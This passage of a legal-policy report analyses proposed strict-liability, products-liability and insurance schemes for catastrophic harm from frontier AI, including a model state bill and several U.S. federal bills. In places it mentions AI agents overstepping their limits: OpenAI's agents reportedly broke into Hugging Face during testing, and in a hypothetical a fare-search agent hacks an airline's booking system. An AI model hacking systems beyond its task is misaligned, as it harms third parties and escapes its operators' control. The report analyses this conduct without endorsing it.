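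That makes the nuclear bargain harder to repeat for AI. Utilities could refuse to build reactors until Congress limited their liability, whereas AI developers have already invested enormous sums without such a promise. They may still accept stricter liability in return for a cap and government support if they and their customers cannot buy insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

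### Proposals to copy the nuclear scheme

Most proposals to adapt one of these statutes for AI are based on Price-Anderson. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that frontier developers carry insurance and face strict, capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, which goes further than Price-Anderson's financial channelling. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium would turn an uncertain future loss into a bill they have to pay now.

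Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and the industry's own safety body once got a utility's top executives removed by sharing warnings they had ignored. But nuclear plants also need licences and face government inspectors, so it is unclear from their record how much insurance would achieve without government oversight. Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

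CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered government backstop for AI catastrophes that private insurers cannot absorb. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model and adds a method for pricing the cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) instead suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a defined disaster happens. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) also considers paying victims without deciding who was at fault, as the federal vaccine compensation programme does.

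Insurers would struggle to price the risk. CSIS reports an industry assessment that generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability because nobody can put a ceiling on the loss, estimate how often it will happen, or give insurers a clear view of how customers use the technology. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, so insurers couldn't spread the risk among unrelated customers as they usually do. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. Price-Anderson allows for a limited supply of insurance by requiring operators of large reactors to buy only as much as they can get on reasonable terms. For AI, that first layer of insurance might be small, leaving the shared second layer to cover most of the losses.

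But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to provide the $15 billion that 95 reactors now promise, each would owe about $3 billion instead of $158 million. A catastrophe might also frighten investors and customers away from every AI company just when the developers had to pay. One advantage of a small pool is that each member has a strong reason to watch the others and may find it easier to do so.

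The scheme would also need a clear trigger. Instruments can measure radiation outside a power plant, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". In the Hugging Face case, for example, investigators needed several days to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. An AI statute could give an agency the final decision, as the NRC has, but victims would have no appeal if the agency refused to declare a catastrophe.

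A cap can also work as a subsidy. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that a cap limits what a company owes without limiting the harm it can do. In the nuclear example, $33.7 billion of the loss lies above the cap. If such an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, others would bear an expected loss of about $3.4 million a year. If the chance were 1 in 100, they would bear $337 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the nuclear cap was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor, but nobody has the accident statistics to support a similar estimate for frontier AI.

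Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a cap set well above that limit, with compulsory insurance, is better than unlimited liability. Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably make developers less active rather than more careful. But one purpose of strict liability is to reduce dangerous activity, as Posner explained in *Indiana Harbor*. The bankruptcy argument is also weaker for the richest developers. Google's parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so a cap at the nuclear level would shield it from damages it could pay.

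## A model state bill declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous

State legislators who want strict liability for frontier AI can start from the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a seven-page model bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published it on July 24, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would make it easier to sue over defective models.

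The ARCH Act's main rule, section 5(b), makes a frontier AI developer strictly liable for all "catastrophic harm" that a frontier AI model causes. In section 5(a), the legislature declares that developing, training and releasing such a model is an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law of this State", so a judge would not have to weigh the Restatement factors. The bill's findings address some of those factors, for example by stating that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, but they omit location and value to the community. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, had already argued that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

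### Which developers and models count

The bill defines a frontier AI developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model. The drafters put the figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. A run of that size would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips that each do a thousand trillion useful operations a second. A frontier AI model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and must be capable of causing catastrophic harm.

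The bill applies the 10²⁶ test to the developer, but its official summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies it to the model. If a company trains one model that meets the test and later releases a small one that is just as dangerous, the bill's text covers the small model, but the summary's version would not. The bill's text is probably better. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California safety bill in 2024, he objected that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

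Neither version covers a company that has never done a training run above the compute threshold, however dangerous its model is. More companies could escape coverage as training methods become more efficient. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explained that an early draft of the California bill addressed this by also covering models that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

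### Which harms count

A frontier model causes catastrophic harm if it causes any of these:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The deaths or injuries can happen in one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. An Illinois bill uses similar figures to limit developers' liability, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

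Only the infrastructure test has no numerical threshold, and the drafters did not define "significant". A court could therefore count a six-hour blackout as catastrophic but not 99 deaths. The Hugging Face incident would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and it would meet the infrastructure test only if a judge treated a platform for sharing AI models as critical infrastructure.

### Ninety-nine deaths, then one hundred

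Suppose a company sells a medication app built on a frontier model. A drug maker changes the strength of its tablets, and the model misreads the change and tells patients to take ten times the right dose. Over ten months, 99 patients die and 300 suffer serious injuries. Assume that a court would award $3 million for each death and that nobody can prove the developer or the app company was careless.

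With 99 deaths, the families have no claim under section 5(b). Their remaining claims under ordinary tort law are negligence, which fails on these facts, and products liability, which requires them to show that the model or the app is a product and was defective.

When a hundredth patient dies in the eleventh month, all hundred families can then claim from the developer without proving carelessness or a defect. The developer's liability for deaths under section 5(b) rises from zero to $300 million.

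| Claim | After 99 deaths | After 100 deaths | What a family has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5(b) | No | Yes, against the developer | The model caused this death and at least 99 others |
| Common-law strict liability, using section 5(a) | Arguable | Arguable | The model caused this death |
| Products liability | Possible | Possible | A product, a defect, and that the defect caused this death |
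| Negligence | Possible, but fails here | Possible, but fails here | Carelessness that caused this death |

The total could be hard to prove. If the developer convinced a jury that one of the hundred patients had died of something else, every family would lose its section 5(b) claim. Separate juries might also reach different totals, although a class action, which the bill allows, could settle the total for everyone.

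It is unclear whether the 300 injured patients could sue after the hundredth death. Section 7(a) lets any "person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but the definition requires a hundred deaths, which no one person can suffer. A court would probably treat the hundred deaths as a threshold and let each victim sue for their own loss, because otherwise nobody could use the section. But the developer would argue that the definition excludes survivors because it covers only harm "that results in" a hundred deaths.

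The 99 families' best argument rests on the declaration in section 5(a), which is not limited to catastrophic harm. Section 8(a) preserves common-law claims, so the families could bring one for an abnormally dangerous activity and rely on the declaration instead of the six-factor test. If a judge agreed, the threshold of 100 deaths would matter much less, and Hugging Face could try the same argument over its stolen data.

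The Future of Life Institute summary describes a narrower rule, in which frontier AI development is ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". A developer would rely on that sentence, on the title of section 5 and on the bill's stated purposes, all of which concern catastrophic harm. The families would reply that section 5(a) contains no such limit, and that blasting is dangerous even before it hurts anyone. Courts usually give more weight to a statute's words than to an advocacy group's summary, so the families would have a real chance of winning this argument. A state could exclude such claims by writing the catastrophic-harm threshold into section 5(a).

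### Why declare an activity dangerous?

Section 5(b) could work without the declaration. The usual reason to include one is that courts have refused to classify the activity as abnormally dangerous, as they have with fracking, which releases gas by forcing fluid into underground rock. Watson (2016) found that no court had classified fracking this way, and McCann (2024) reported that courts were still refusing to. Watson wanted courts and legislators to declare fracking abnormally dangerous, according to the University of Dayton's *Fracking Fault Lines* (2016).

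Declaring frontier AI development "abnormally dangerous" also saves drafting. Courts have long decided what counts as causation and which defences apply in blasting cases, and a legislature that uses the courts' term can adopt those rules instead of writing its own.

Maryland's Senate tried this approach with fracking in 2015. The original version of the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2015) expressly made fracking companies strictly liable and presumed that they had caused harm to people living near their wells. The General Assembly's *Amendments to Senate Bill 458* removed the presumption, changed the definition of fracking from "a drilling technique" to "an ultrahazardous and abnormally dangerous activity", and raised the minimum pollution insurance from $1 million to $10 million.

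Even the bill's sponsor, Senator Zirkin, gave conflicting accounts of what the new words would do. According to Rabner and Shastry (2015), he said they meant strict liability, so a company would pay if its equipment malfunctioned even though it had followed industry standards. But in an argument with Senator Waugh, who opposed the bill, he said a victim would have to prove negligence first. Waugh complained that senators were calling fracking dangerous without taking evidence. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 17, according to LegiScan's *MD SB458* (2015), but it died in the House, so no court interpreted it.

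Colorado legislators tried a free-standing rule the next year. *Colorado 2016 HB1310 Engrossed* (2016) would have made oil and gas operators strictly liable for earthquakes they caused, and it specified what a plaintiff had to show to make an initial case on causation. This approach takes more drafting but leaves judges with less guesswork.

### Limits that could come with the common law

The ARCH Act combines a declaration with a free-standing rule, so developers could argue that the common law's limits apply to both. One limit is that strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, which is why the mink farmer in *Foster v. Preston Mill* lost. If a frontier model that an ambulance service depends on stopped working and 100 patients died waiting, the developer would argue that an outage is not what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. The families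 would point out that section 5(b) covers "all catastrophic harm".

Criminal misuse is a more serious problem for the bill. The Future of Life Institute summary's example of catastrophic harm is a model that helps develop a bioweapon, but a terrorist would use that weapon, so the developer could rely on the handgun decisions. Section 4(b) bars a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously, but not from blaming a criminal. A court could still hold the developer liable based on the bill's finding that every catastrophic harm a model causes results from decisions by the people who made it, but a sentence in section 5 covering criminal misuse would be much safer.

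The ARCH Act may also be unclear about lost income. A blackout may cost businesses a great deal of income without damaging their property, and tort law usually does not compensate that kind of loss. Congress listed lost profits in the Oil Pollution Act, but the ARCH Act has no list of damages. A judge could read "all catastrophic harm" as including lost income, or could keep the usual rule because the legislature did not clearly change it.

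### Several developers and published weights

Under section 5(c), all the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. If one company trained the model behind the medication app and another frontier developer fine-tuned it, a family could collect the full $3 million from either. The company that paid could then recover a share from the other, based on how much each contributed to the harm. But a small company that fine-tuned the model would not be in the chain if it had never done a 10²⁶ run, and the Act would not let the original developer recover a share from it.

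Section 5(d) makes developers that publish their models' weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, within five years of release. Section 5(b) has no foreseeability test and no five-year limit. If section 5(d) replaces section 5(b) for published weights, a company that publishes its model's weights faces narrower liability than one that keeps control of its model. If section 5(d) only adds to section 5(b), the five-year limit has almost no effect, because section 5(b) already covers later harm.

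Courts try to give every clause some effect, so they would probably apply the five-year limit. A developer that published weights in January 2027 would then owe nothing under the Act for an attack in February 2032, although copies of the weights could be just as dangerous. This liability rule might encourage developers to publish their weights, as Arnold had warned the Senate the wrong rule could.

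Section 5(d) also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill uses repeatedly but never defines. It is probably left over from an earlier draft. The bill excludes single-task models from being "high-capability", where the companion bill's almost identical sentence uses "frontier AI model". The definitions' numbering also skips from (3) to (5). A court would probably treat the two terms as synonyms, but developers could argue that legislators usually intend a different meaning when they use a different term.

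### Customers, contracts and insurance

Section 6 exempts businesses that use, resell or build on somebody else's frontier model, along with cloud providers, ordinary users, makers of software tools, and universities. The exemption applies only to liability under the Act. In the medication example, families could still sue the app company for negligence, which Trout's proposal would rule out.

The drafters worried that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies. Section 7(c) therefore overrides contract terms that limit liability under the Act or require arbitration, although federal law may displace the arbitration provision. It also voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act.

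That wording is too broad because an insurance policy is such a contract. An insurer facing a $300 million claim could argue that the Act had cancelled the developer's policy. A court would probably reject the argument because the findings show that the drafters had customers in mind, but the uncertainty could make insurance harder to buy. The companion bill avoids the problem by voiding only indemnities from companies in the model's value chain. Congress addressed the same problem in CERCLA by expressly allowing insurance.

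The ARCH Act also does not require insurance, create a compensation fund or cap damages. Without a cap, a judge would probably apply the state's ordinary damages rules, including any general limit on awards for pain and suffering. But a judge could not add an insurance requirement or a fund. If a developer could not pay, victims could claim from any other frontier developer in the chain, or from a parent company that ran the developer's AI work day to day, but not from passive investors.

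### What counts as a violation?

Section 7(a) allows a suit by someone who suffers catastrophic harm "from a violation of §5". But section 5 only makes developers pay for harm and forbids nothing, so a company can comply with it fully and still cause a disaster. Read literally, section 7(a) would never allow anyone to sue. A court would almost certainly interpret "violation" as harm for which section 5 makes the developer liable, because one of the bill's stated purposes is to give victims a remedy.

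The ambiguity of "violation" matters more when the state's attorney general sues, because civil penalties can reach $5 million "per violation", with no limit if the harm involves critical infrastructure. In the medication example, the maximum is $500 million if each death is a violation, but $5 million if the faulty model is a single violation. Courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly, so the lower figure is more likely. The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, but a judge would want to know what unlawful conduct to stop, and the Act does not make training or releasing a model unlawful.

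Victims have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The drafters did not explain how this deadline applies when harm becomes catastrophic only after more people die, or whether deaths before the Act takes effect count towards the hundred.

### The companion bill

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* does not require a minimum number of deaths. It would classify frontier models as products, even when a company provides them as an online service, and treat their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid being treated as a manufacturer by proving that someone else substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. The bill would cover harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer released the model earlier.

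Victims would still have to prove a defect. Judges would consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety measures, and whether it had tested the model properly. Many of these questions are similar to those in a negligence case. The families in the medication example could argue that the model was defective because nobody had to approve a change in dose, and they could argue this whether one, 99 or 100 people had died.

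The app company would be more exposed to liability under this bill than under the ARCH Act. If the model was defective and the app company's own conduct helped cause the deaths, it could owe the families their full losses. The official summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is confusing about who can be liable. It describes liability as falling only on frontier developers, but also includes distributors and businesses that use the models.

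The companion bill would also require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of their models' behaviour for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce these records, a court could assume that they would have hurt its case. The ARCH Act has no such rule. Victims suing under it would not need to prove carelessness, but they might still need a developer's logs to prove that its model caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* also warns that developers' secrecy about testing and safety makes it hard to decide who should be liable. A state that passed only the ARCH Act would benefit from adding the record-keeping rule.

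### Has any state introduced either bill?

No state legislator appears to have introduced either bill by early December 2026, though one could have used the text under another title. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions before the bills came out in July, so the 2027 sessions will be a better test of legislators' interest.

State legislators often copy model bills. Proposals on AI personhood in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all contain the same list of 11 prohibitions, taken from a Utah law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In October, New Jersey legislators introduced a bill based on model legislation from three other advocacy groups. It would treat chatbots as consumer products and could make their providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella's *New Jersey bill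 aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A state that adopted the ARCH Act would go well beyond those laws.

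## Other bills: what triggers liability and who pays

Under the ARCH Act, the model state bill, a developer pays when a disaster reaches a certain size. Four proposals in Congress and one from Rhode Island use other triggers, such as a defect in the AI system, a missing safeguard, or something an AI agent did to an outsider.

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to look for cheap fares. The agent breaks into an airline's booking system and knocks it offline for a day, costing the airline $2 million in refunds and lost sales. The airline has no contract with the developer, and nobody can show that the developer or the travel company was careless. Whether the airline can recover its money depends heavily on which bill applies.

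### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car. If a defect in the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

The bill has no computing threshold. It covers any software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, using machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods". That could include a hospital's scheduling program as well as a frontier model.

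A victim could win by proving any one of these against a developer:

- it designed the system carelessly;
- it carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- it made a specific promise about the system that turned out to be false;
- it sold or distributed the system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people using or misusing it in a foreseeable way.

Only the claim for a defective condition imposes strict liability. The developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", but the victim would still have to prove the defect, so this is products liability rather than strict liability for an activity.

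The bill does not define a defective condition. To prove careless design, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. An agent hacking an airline when asked to find a fare looks like a good example. But the bill attaches both rules to the careless design claim, so the airline could use the inference to show a defect and still lose because it could not prove carelessness. The strict claim has no such inference written into it. A court could borrow one from state products liability law, but the developer would then ask it to borrow the alternative design requirement too.

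Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, the strictest part of ordinary products liability. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack, the maker pays however good its inspections were. The bill instead counts a model's "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of its design. This stops a developer from arguing that it never designed the behaviour that caused the harm, but it also makes it harder for a victim to argue that the behaviour is a manufacturing defect.

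The harms that count go well beyond those in a traditional claim for an abnormally dangerous activity. They include financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and some distortions of a person's behaviour. The airline's lost sales and Hugging Face's cost of rebuilding its machines would both qualify.

Yet neither company may be able to sue. Section 301 lets the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals, and classes of individuals bring a case. The bill's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, so "individual" probably does not include a corporation. This looks like a mistake, since the heading of the developer liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but a developer's lawyers would raise it. The airline might have to sue under state law instead.

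Hugging Face would run into another obstacle, because the strict claim and the alternative design test both depend on the system's condition at the time of "sale or distribution". One of the two models that OpenAI was testing was a research model it never meant to release. The bill therefore suits claims about a chatbot that a company has put on the market much better than claims about an accident inside a laboratory.

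A developer could not enforce contract terms that waived a customer's rights, dictated where or how the customer could sue, or "unreasonably" limited liability. Reasonable limits would still be enforceable, so a large bank that negotiated a damages cap in return for a lower price might be held to that cap.

A victim would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. The bill resembles CERCLA in that respect.

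### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft, for comment before formal introduction. The bill would require developers and businesses that deploy their systems to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Victims could bring claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and the bill would void contract terms that waive those rights.

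This part of the draft depends on fault, because a duty of care is the starting point of a negligence claim. It would still help some victims. The airline could lose an ordinary negligence case because the judge decided that the developer owed no duty to a stranger with a purely financial loss. A statutory duty could prevent that ruling if its wording covered people who don't use the system. The airline would then have to prove that the developer was not careful enough, which it cannot do on these facts.

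The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the draft as a move towards products liability. The draft's strict liability claim, like the one in the AI LEAD Act, therefore concerns a defective product rather than a dangerous activity.

Congress has struggled to agree even on a duty of care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a Senate bill on children's online safety would require platforms to use reasonable care when designing features that keep minors engaged. The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, without that language.

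### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley took a different approach after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. He and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The existing law was written for human hackers. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish ask whether it applies to a company when an autonomous agent commits the act.

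The bill sets separate tests for developers and operators, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, whoever deploys the agent, would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Both would face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

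The developer's test is close to negligence, and Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as setting reasonable limits on hacking skills. However, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which covered Hawley's plans just before the bill came out, describes liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, whereas a negligent company may simply have failed to notice it. Under either test, the airline would have to show that the developer was at fault, so this is not strict liability.

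The bill would fit the Hugging Face facts better. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they might be able to hack. The parties would argue over whether its test environment and its response to two alarms were reasonable. Hugging Face could also sue as a company, because the existing hacking law gives a civil claim to anyone who suffers damage or loss, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year.

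But the same provision of the hacking law bars civil suits for the negligent design of computer software. Congress added that bar to protect software companies whose ordinary security flaws let hackers in. A bill that makes developers liable for missing safeguards has to override the bar, at least for AI agents, or developers would try to use it to get cases dismissed.

Hawley presented his plans at a Senate hearing on September 30, where he called AI agents "a product" and said their makers should pay if the agents crashed a hospital emergency room. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, also reports that he wants product liability standards. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, went further at the hearing and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Ohm also thought state tort law was flexible enough to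 handle part of the problem.

### Harm to outsiders: the CLAIM Act and Rhode Island

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a proposal much closer to Ohm's. Her discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, concerns harm that developers' agents cause, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

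That is true strict liability, provided the final text doesn't also require a defect. The airline would have to prove that the agent caused its losses, and the developer could not use its testing records as a defence. A ban on waivers matters less here than in the AI LEAD Act, because an outsider has usually signed nothing with the developer.

A rule of this kind needs a limit, since an agent can cost outsiders money without doing anything wrong. If the travel company's agent had simply found cheaper seats on another airline, the first airline would also have lost sales, but few people would say the developer should pay for that. Trahan seems to have such a limit in mind, since the title of her draft includes the word "misconduct".

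Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Senator Victoria Gu introduced in 2025, would in essence make a developer liable to people who were not using its model if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. If a model broke into an airline's booking system, the airline would probably win, because breaking in is a crime when a person does it. The airline would have no claim if the model only found a cheaper fare, since that is not a wrong of any kind.

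Under the Rhode Island bill, a developer's liability depends on whether the model was at fault, not whether the developer was. Employers already face a similar rule. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the company pays, however well it trained the driver. The bill is stricter than negligence, because careful testing does not protect the developer, but narrower than the rule for blasting, under which the blaster pays even if everything on the site went according to plan.

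The comparison works less well for wrongs that depend on a state of mind. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a court would have to decide what that means for a model that gave a customer false information. It works better for negligence, where the court can ask what a careful person doing the same job would have done.

The bill did not pass. New Jersey's chatbot bill could also make companies pay without fault, but it is meant to protect people who talk to chatbots, so it does little for an airline that has never used one.

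| Bill | What the victim has to prove | Who may sue | Harm that counts | Contract waivers | True strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a false promise, or a defect | Individuals, classes, attorneys general | Physical, property, financial, reputational, emotional | Void, apart from reasonable limits on liability | No, the strict claim needs a defect |
| Trump America AI Act draft | Carelessness, a broken warranty, or a defective product | Private victims and attorneys general | Foreseeable harm | Void | No |
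| Hawley-Murphy bill | Hacking, a missing safeguard, and that the developer knew or should have known of the ability | Hacking victims and attorneys general | Damage or loss from hacking | No ban reported | No |
| CLAIM Act draft | That the developer's agent caused the harm | Third parties | Harm by AI agents | No ban reported, but outsiders have seldom signed anything | Yes |
| Rhode Island S 358 | That the model did something wrongful by human standards | People not using the model | Injuries to non-users | Outsiders have seldom signed anything | Yes, though the model's conduct must be wrongful |

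None of the four federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Their prospects after that are uncertain. Hawley has Democratic partners on both of his bills, but Roll Call notes that his position puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Most other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. President Trump had just met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". According to Eastland, his new AI task force warned developers on October 9 to disclose incidents and repair any harm or face unspecified consequences. Victims cannot base a lawsuit on either the commitments or the warning.

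### When the developer cannot pay

The trigger determines whether a developer owes money but doesn't ensure that the developer can pay. The four federal proposals concentrate on who is liable, and the AI LEAD Act contains no insurance requirement, cap or compensation fund.

It does contain an unusual substitute. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of an American court, section 302 would allow a court to make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. In the airline example, the travel company would ordinarily get out of the case early, because it used the agent as the developer intended. If the developer went bankrupt, the travel company could owe the full $2 million. It could then claim the money back, but a claim against a bankrupt company is usually not worth much.

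This gives businesses a reason to check a developer's finances before relying on its model, and perhaps to insist that it carry insurance. That incentive works for a $2 million loss, but an accident big enough to bankrupt a frontier developer will also bankrupt most of the developer's customers.

Bankruptcy also changes how careful a developer has reason to be. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is:

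1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so the amount it expects to pay is:

1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion

The developer has a financial reason to prevent only 4% of the expected harm. Suppose $1 billion of extra testing would halve the chance of disaster. The testing would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But under strict liability, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $0.1 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

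Negligence has the same problem. A developer that could escape liability altogether by doing the testing would save the full $0.2 billion, which is still much less than $1 billion, so a state cannot fix the problem by choosing a different trigger for liability. The problem is smaller for the richest companies, unless they have put the dangerous work in a subsidiary with little money of its own.

A cap on damages widens the gap if it is lower than what the developer could pay, and otherwise has no effect. A $100 billion cap would change nothing for this developer, but a cap at the nuclear industry's $16.3 billion would reduce its expected payment from $200 million to $163 million. A compensation fund would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if the riskier ones had to contribute more.

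### Compulsory insurance

Weil has proposed that legislatures require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as a model's dangerous abilities increase. As in Trout's proposal, developers would pay for the risk in advance through their premiums.

If the law required $100 billion of cover, an insurer that charged only the expected cost of claims would set the premium at 1% of that, or $1 billion. The developer could still lose $20 billion of its own, so the premium would add to its existing expected cost of $0.2 billion, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the extra testing halved both the risk and the premium, it would save the developer $0.6 billion. That is six times the saving without insurance, but still less than the cost of the testing.

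Even this calculation assumes a market for $100 billion of cover, which does not exist. For OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover, the same calculation gives a premium of $3 million, too little to affect a decision about releasing a model. Requiring $100 billion today would probably stop a developer of this size from releasing the model. Some supporters of strict liability might welcome that result, but a legislature should choose it openly rather than by setting an insurance requirement that nobody can meet.

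The premium also has to depend on what the developer does. If an insurer charged every developer the same price, the insurance would give them no added reason to test. To price each developer's risk, insurers would need access to models and safety records that developers usually keep secret.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other proposal would make developers pay for the risk of large accidents when small ones occur. Courts normally award punitive damages, which are added to compensation, to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them without such conduct, when an accident the developer can afford to pay for reveals the risk of a larger one it could not afford.

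In the example, $4.8 billion of the expected harm would never reach the developer. Suppose that whatever might cause the disaster also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first, with $10 million of damage. For the developer to expect to pay the missing $4.8 billion, a court would have to award:

$4.8 billion ÷ 50% = $9.6 billion

The developer could pay that. It would have a strong reason to do the extra testing before anything went wrong, even though the disaster itself might never happen.

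The calculation depends on small accidents being common. If the chance of one were only 10%, the award would have to be $48 billion, more than twice what the developer is worth. Because the developer has only $20 billion to lose, the scheme can close the whole gap only if the chance of a revealing accident is at least 24%. It would do nothing about a disaster that happened without a smaller accident first. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and the award would change by billions of dollars depending on whether the jury accepted one expert's estimate of 1% or another's of 0.1%.

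The Constitution is also a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in this example is 960 times the compensation. The Court did uphold an award 526 times the actual damages in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit over the small accident.

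A legislature might avoid some of these limits by requiring developers to pay the extra money to the state as a civil penalty. The AI LEAD Act would already allow the federal Attorney General to seek civil penalties, but section 301 sets no amount and no method for calculating one. To put Weil's idea into practice, Congress would have to tell judges how to put a dollar value on a disaster that did not happen.

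## Strict liability in civil-law countries and the European Union

European countries have also had to decide who may extend strict liability to new dangerous activities. In civil-law countries such as Germany and Italy, most private law comes from a code enacted by the legislature, and judges apply the code instead of making rules case by case. German legislators name each dangerous activity in its own statute, while Italian legislators wrote one general clause and left judges to decide which activities it covers. In Norway, which has no civil code, judges created strict liability themselves. Since 2020, politicians in the European Union have debated whether to add a common rule for AI.

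### Germany's separate statutes

Under Germany's Civil Code, people normally pay only for harm they cause on purpose or through carelessness. Legislators have made exceptions for one technology at a time, starting with a Prussian railway law in 1838. Later statutes impose strict liability for cars, aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines and genetic engineering, among other things.

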